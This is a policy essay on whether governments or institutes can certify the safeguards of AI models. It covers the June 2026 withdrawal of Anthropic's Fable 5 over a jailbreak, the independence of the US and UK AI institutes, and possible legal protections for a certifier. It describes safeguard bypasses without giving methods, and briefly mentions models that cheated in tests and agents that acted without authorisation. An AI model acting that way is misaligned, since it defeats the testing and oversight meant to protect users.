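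Other industries issue the narrow kind of certificate. UL, an American product-testing company, rates some safes by how long they resist a skilled team with ordinary tools, so a TL-30 safe has withstood 30 minutes of working time. The rating is useful because the owner can add an alarm that brings the police sooner than that. Open weights have no such alarm, so an attacker can work undisturbed for months. One person who removes a model's safeguards can also share the result with everyone, whereas a burglar has to open each safe separately.

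Supporters of the narrow certificate still have a good case. AISI observed in August 2025 that the public does not know how developers evaluate the safeguards on open-weight models or how well they work. A dated statement with a budget would supply that information and let customers and officials compare models. It would also reward developers who filter their training data thoroughly, since models with only token filtering would do worse under attack. A rating in hours or dollars can improve even if no system is unbreakable. The UK government's summary of UK AISI's trends report already uses the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak as a measure of progress.

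Critics have reason to doubt that people would notice the limits in a narrowly worded certificate. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that their models resisted a stated amount of further training and failed against a combined attack. A co-author omitted both limits in the University of Oxford (2025) press release, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". A company's marketing department would probably omit such limits too. Developers might also learn to defend against the listed attacks and neglect the rest. An expiry date would help little, because the weights would remain in circulation after the certificate lapsed.

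Sexton and others who prefer the broad wording can object that a list of what the testers tried leaves the decision to the reader. A law could solve this by setting the pass mark. For example, Parliament could forbid publication unless a model had stayed below a stated score after an attack costing $5 million. Legislators would then be responsible for choosing the sum and the score, and testers would only have to report whether the model had passed.

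Under such a rule, a model like gpt-oss, which stayed below its developer's danger level after an attack costing millions, might well have passed. A highly capable model whose developer relied on removable safeguards would probably fail, because the published attacks on such safeguards have cost so little. The rule would in effect limit how capable an open-weight model could be in the listed fields until someone invented a much stronger safeguard.

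Tests provide stronger grounds for refusing a certificate than for granting one. One successful attack within the budget shows that the safeguard does not meet the requirement, and later discoveries cannot reverse that finding for the same weights. Failed attacks show only that the safeguard withstood those attacks, and the certifier would have to repeat the tests for as long as people use the model.

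## Independence from governments and developers

A hospital buying an AI model cannot spend six weeks attacking the model's safeguards. If it relied on a certificate, it would be trusting the certifier to fail a bad model regardless of who built it or who was in power. Neither institute has much legal protection against pressure, because governments can replace its leaders and developers can stop sending it models. The events of June 2026 showed how US officials behave when they want to stop a release.

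### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted organisations that defend computer systems. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. Anthropic later made the stronger claim, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), that officials had explicitly approved the launch. A written certificate would have shown whether they had.

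Amazon researchers then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, but it also competes with Anthropic by selling its own AI models.

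Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Washington time, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unexplained national security threat, according to Axios' source at Anthropic. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. From then on, Anthropic needed government approval before any foreign national could use either model, and a breach could bring criminal penalties.

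American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off worldwide. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

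On 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, after the department's export bureau decided that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, the day Anthropic published its commitments to work more closely with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he reserved the right in his letter to reimpose them if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. A certificate would also need a rule for withdrawal, but "circumstances" is too vague a condition for customers to predict when they might lose access again.

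### What the testers had found

UK AISI, American officials and others had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Amazon's narrower method got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic. The two results were compatible because Fable 5's safeguards could be stronger than those of any earlier model and still have a gap.

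The officials' best argument is that Fable 5 is the Mythos model with filters around it, so even a harmless bypass shows that the filters can fail, and a hostile user might find a wider one. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models had not passed the bar that Mythos set and so raised no similar concern. Anthropic judged the bypass by the output it let through, which weaker models could also produce. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, agreed that the government had overreacted.

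Either approach could make a reasonable rule, but nobody had chosen one before the launch. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials demanded guardrails that users could not bypass, which many security experts think no developer can currently provide.

The US center's part in the order is hard to establish. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the center's job. His answer does not establish that the center's staff had examined Amazon's finding. Any such examination must have been quick, because less than a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the ultimatum.

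Officials may have been relying on an older view of Mythos. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. The agency became worried after Anthropic extended Mythos access to about 50 more organisations, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. If that was the main reason for the order, the jailbreak gave officials an occasion to make a decision they already wanted to make.

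The clearest evidence about the center comes from after the order. Anthropic wrote that by 30 June the center's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that other officials had treated as a national security failure. But the public learned this from the developer, which had an interest in reporting a favourable verdict.

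Kessler also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to sign off on the letter, although they review applications for export licences. A company applying to export a model would thus have faced a more formal process than the one the government used to take a model off the market.

### OpenAI's staged release

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI began the limited release of GPT-5.6 that the government had requested. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gave a milder account, saying that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government.

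OpenAI had concluded that Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's own safety rules. Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but in OpenAI's tests it did not turn them into a complete working attack without help. OpenAI said such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release, so the government's request may not have been the only reason for the caution. But OpenAI also said it was going along with the request because it believed this was the best way to reach more customers within weeks.

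Both models were on general sale in July. Neither company had received a certificate, and the government had published no test that either model had passed or failed.

### Who controls releases now

For hosted American models, the White House and the Commerce Department already have something close to a veto. A person familiar with the June order told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime." Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary route. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". His statement is hard to reconcile with the White House's position that the government does not approve releases.

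The veto may not be lawful. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that Congress never designed these export powers for publicly available AI systems, and that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Anthropic obeyed the letter the same evening and negotiated. To challenge it in court, the company would have had to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action, and its main product would have stayed offline during the case.

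Officials also talked a lot about the company's attitude. A senior official said that Anthropic's reaction to the concerns had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another source told Axios that the solution might simply be for the company to change its attitude so that everyone felt "safe, secure and happy". A certifier could fairly examine how a company responds to a reported flaw, since a slow response leaves users exposed, but it would have to specify what response it required and by when.

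Sexton asks whether officials would have issued the same order after a call about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable. The administration had already clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, though a White House official told Axios that the dispute was unrelated. Some evidence also counts against simple favouritism, since officials had earlier approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and they restricted OpenAI's model too. Still, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a 90-minute ultimatum after its launch. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that difference was due to the models rather than the companies, and a certificate from the same officials would raise the same doubt.

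This informal control would be much weaker for open-weight models. American export rules generally do not cover software its maker has already published for anyone to download, and officials planned to limit their pre-release reviews to closed models.

### The US center after April

The center might have offered a more neutral source of decisions, but its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed them within days (Associated Press, via ABC News). The successor, Chris Fall, lasted about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that NIST's parent department confirmed his resignation on 20 July. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the center's acting director. Nobody has shown that either director left because of a finding about a model, but a buyer would reasonably wonder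 how firmly the next director could resist pressure.

The center also stopped publishing most of its evaluations, probably in June. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* relayed reports that officials gave the instruction to stop within days of the 2 June executive order. The Associated Press mentioned August, but that is when Congress began asking why publication had stopped.

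Some of the center's work still came out during the halt. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI appeared on 23 July, and NIST published its draft on measuring uplift in November. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model. If the center reported on foreign models but not American ones, it would appear to be promoting its own country's industry, though one joint assessment is too little to establish such a pattern. The Associated Press contrasted the center with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, which shares its data with the public.

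In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics worry that White House officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry.

Others see an advantage in the arrangement, because being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The June episode supports the point about prominence, since center staff in the room could have told officials what the earlier evaluations had covered and how serious the new finding was.

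The argument about money is weaker because Congress sets the center's budget, although a president who valued its work could ask for more and press members to agree. Influence gained this way would also depend on the president's interest, which could change with the news or an election. Although access to the president helps an adviser be heard, it could harm a certifier, whose customers need to know that it would refuse a model the president wanted released.

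The arrangement could also make records harder to get. Courts have ruled that the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records, does not cover White House staff whose only function is to advise the president. The act covers the center's files at the Commerce Department, but it might not cover advice that moved into such a White House office.

### The unpublished framework

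The government's rules for testing new models are already the subject of a lawsuit under that act. The White House finished its voluntary framework on 1 August. Two days later an official confirmed that it was ready and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but did not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The government therefore invited the companies whose models it would be testing to discuss rules that their customers could not read.

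On 1 September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It sought answers to its August requests for the framework, the names of participating companies, and the legal authority behind the scheme. The same day, it asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or independent experts, which companies may release products.

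This slightly overstates the law, since the June order rejects compulsory licensing, but in practice it is close to what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of hacking tests would help developers train their models to pass and might teach attackers something. That does not justify hiding who decides, how long they have, what happens after a bad result, or which companies take part.

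### UK AISI's ties to ministers and developers

UK AISI has had a steadier few years, but its legal position is no stronger. It is part of a government department and has no separate legal existence, and ministers answer to Parliament for its work. For most of its history that department was DSIT, which was also responsible for attracting AI companies to Britain. In February 2025, DSIT announced both the institute's new name and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. That July it signed an agreement with OpenAI that also covered investment in data centres. Ministers would have had an obvious reason to dislike the institute refusing either company a certificate.

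The move to the Cabinet Office in 2026 somewhat separated AI policy from the old technology department, but the Cabinet Office serves a prime minister who also wants AI investment. Other ministries have similar conflicts. Britain's transport department, for instance, promotes flying, but a separate statutory body, the Civil Aviation Authority, oversees airline safety.

UK AISI's leaders have no statutory right to publish material that ministers want to keep quiet. Their publishing record is still good, and in 2026 it included unflattering reports on models that cheated in tests and agents that acted without authorisation. Outsiders cannot know what they held back, because ministers decline even to confirm which models are being tested. The public often learns about flaws in unreleased models from the developers' own documents, so developers also have some control over what is disclosed.

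Both institutes hire from the companies whose models they test. Geoffrey Irving, who became UK AISI's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, the US center's first head of AI safety, had led research at OpenAI. Officials have also gone on to work for AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the center's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year, though he said he would give the money to charity.

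None of this shows that a tester has gone easy on a developer. Former employees know how companies build their safeguards and are probably better at breaking them. But conflicts of interest would be a greater concern if the institutes started issuing certificates. A tester who hopes to work at OpenAI can now report a flaw bluntly with little risk to their job prospects, because the report cannot stop a launch. If the report could block a certificate, it could cost the company tens of millions of dollars.

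Gifts in kind create a similar difficulty. Anthropic promised the US government computing power and staff, and it was among the backers of the Alignment Project, a research fund that UK AISI launched in 2025. Such help is useful while the center's budget is small, but a certifier that ran its tests on an applicant's computers would depend on the applicant's goodwill. The FDA also takes money from drug companies, but Congress establishes the fees by law, and a company cannot stop paying because it dislikes a decision.

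The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. After two crashes killed 346 people, congressional investigators criticised the conflicts of interest this created, and Congress tightened the rules in 2020. An AI developer's engineers can reasonably explain a model to testers, but they should have no part in judging the result.

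### Legal protections for a certifier

Different protections answer different worries:

| Worry | Protection | What it would not solve |
|---|---|---|
| The government dismisses officials over unwelcome findings | Fixed terms, with dismissal only for a stated cause or with legislators' consent | The government could still cut the budget |
| Officials bury a bad result | A duty to publish each result by a deadline, with any classified part going to a committee of legislators | Testers might soften their wording |
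| Officials block a model on thin evidence | Written reasons and a quick appeal to a court or tribunal | Wrongly issued certificates |
| Testers favour a developer | A ban on owning shares in AI companies, a waiting period before joining one, and fees set by law | Friendships, and a harder job recruiting |
| A developer punishes criticism by withholding its next model | A legal duty to provide models | Pressure from a foreign government |

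The Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes Britain's official economic forecasts, is a good model for the first two. It has a legal duty to report and complete discretion over how it does so. The Chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. Parliament could give UK AISI's director the same position without making the institute a certifier. That independence would make the institute's findings more credible, whoever used them.

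Fixed terms are harder to guarantee in the United States. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not restrict a president's power to dismiss the single director of a powerful agency. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), it had allowed such a restriction for a lesser official with narrow duties. The head of a center that only tested models and published results would therefore have a better chance of being protected than one who could block a release. That favours protecting the testers and leaving the release decision to someone else.

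A duty to publish test results would be simpler and might do more good. If the center had been required to publish a summary of its Fable 5 tests before the June order, Lutnick could still have acted, but he would have had to explain why he disagreed with the results. Publication would also expose a certifier that passed a weak model from a favoured company.

Publication and appeal worked together in a dispute at the FDA. In December 2011 Kathleen Sebelius, then health secretary, overruled the agency when it was ready to let girls of any age buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step without a prescription. The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, publicly stated her disagreement. In April 2013 a federal judge called the secretary's decision politically motivated and ordered the agency to lift the age limits on such drugs. Sixteen months would be far too long for an AI developer to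 wait, so an appeal over a model would need a deadline of days or weeks.

Appeals also protect companies much better than the public. A developer will sue if it is refused a certificate, but it will never challenge one it was wrongly given. A rival or a consumer group could challenge a bad approval only if the law allowed it, and once a model's weights were public, winning in court would come too late to recover them. A certifier of open-weight models would therefore have to publish its findings some weeks before the developer published the weights, so that other experts could object in time.
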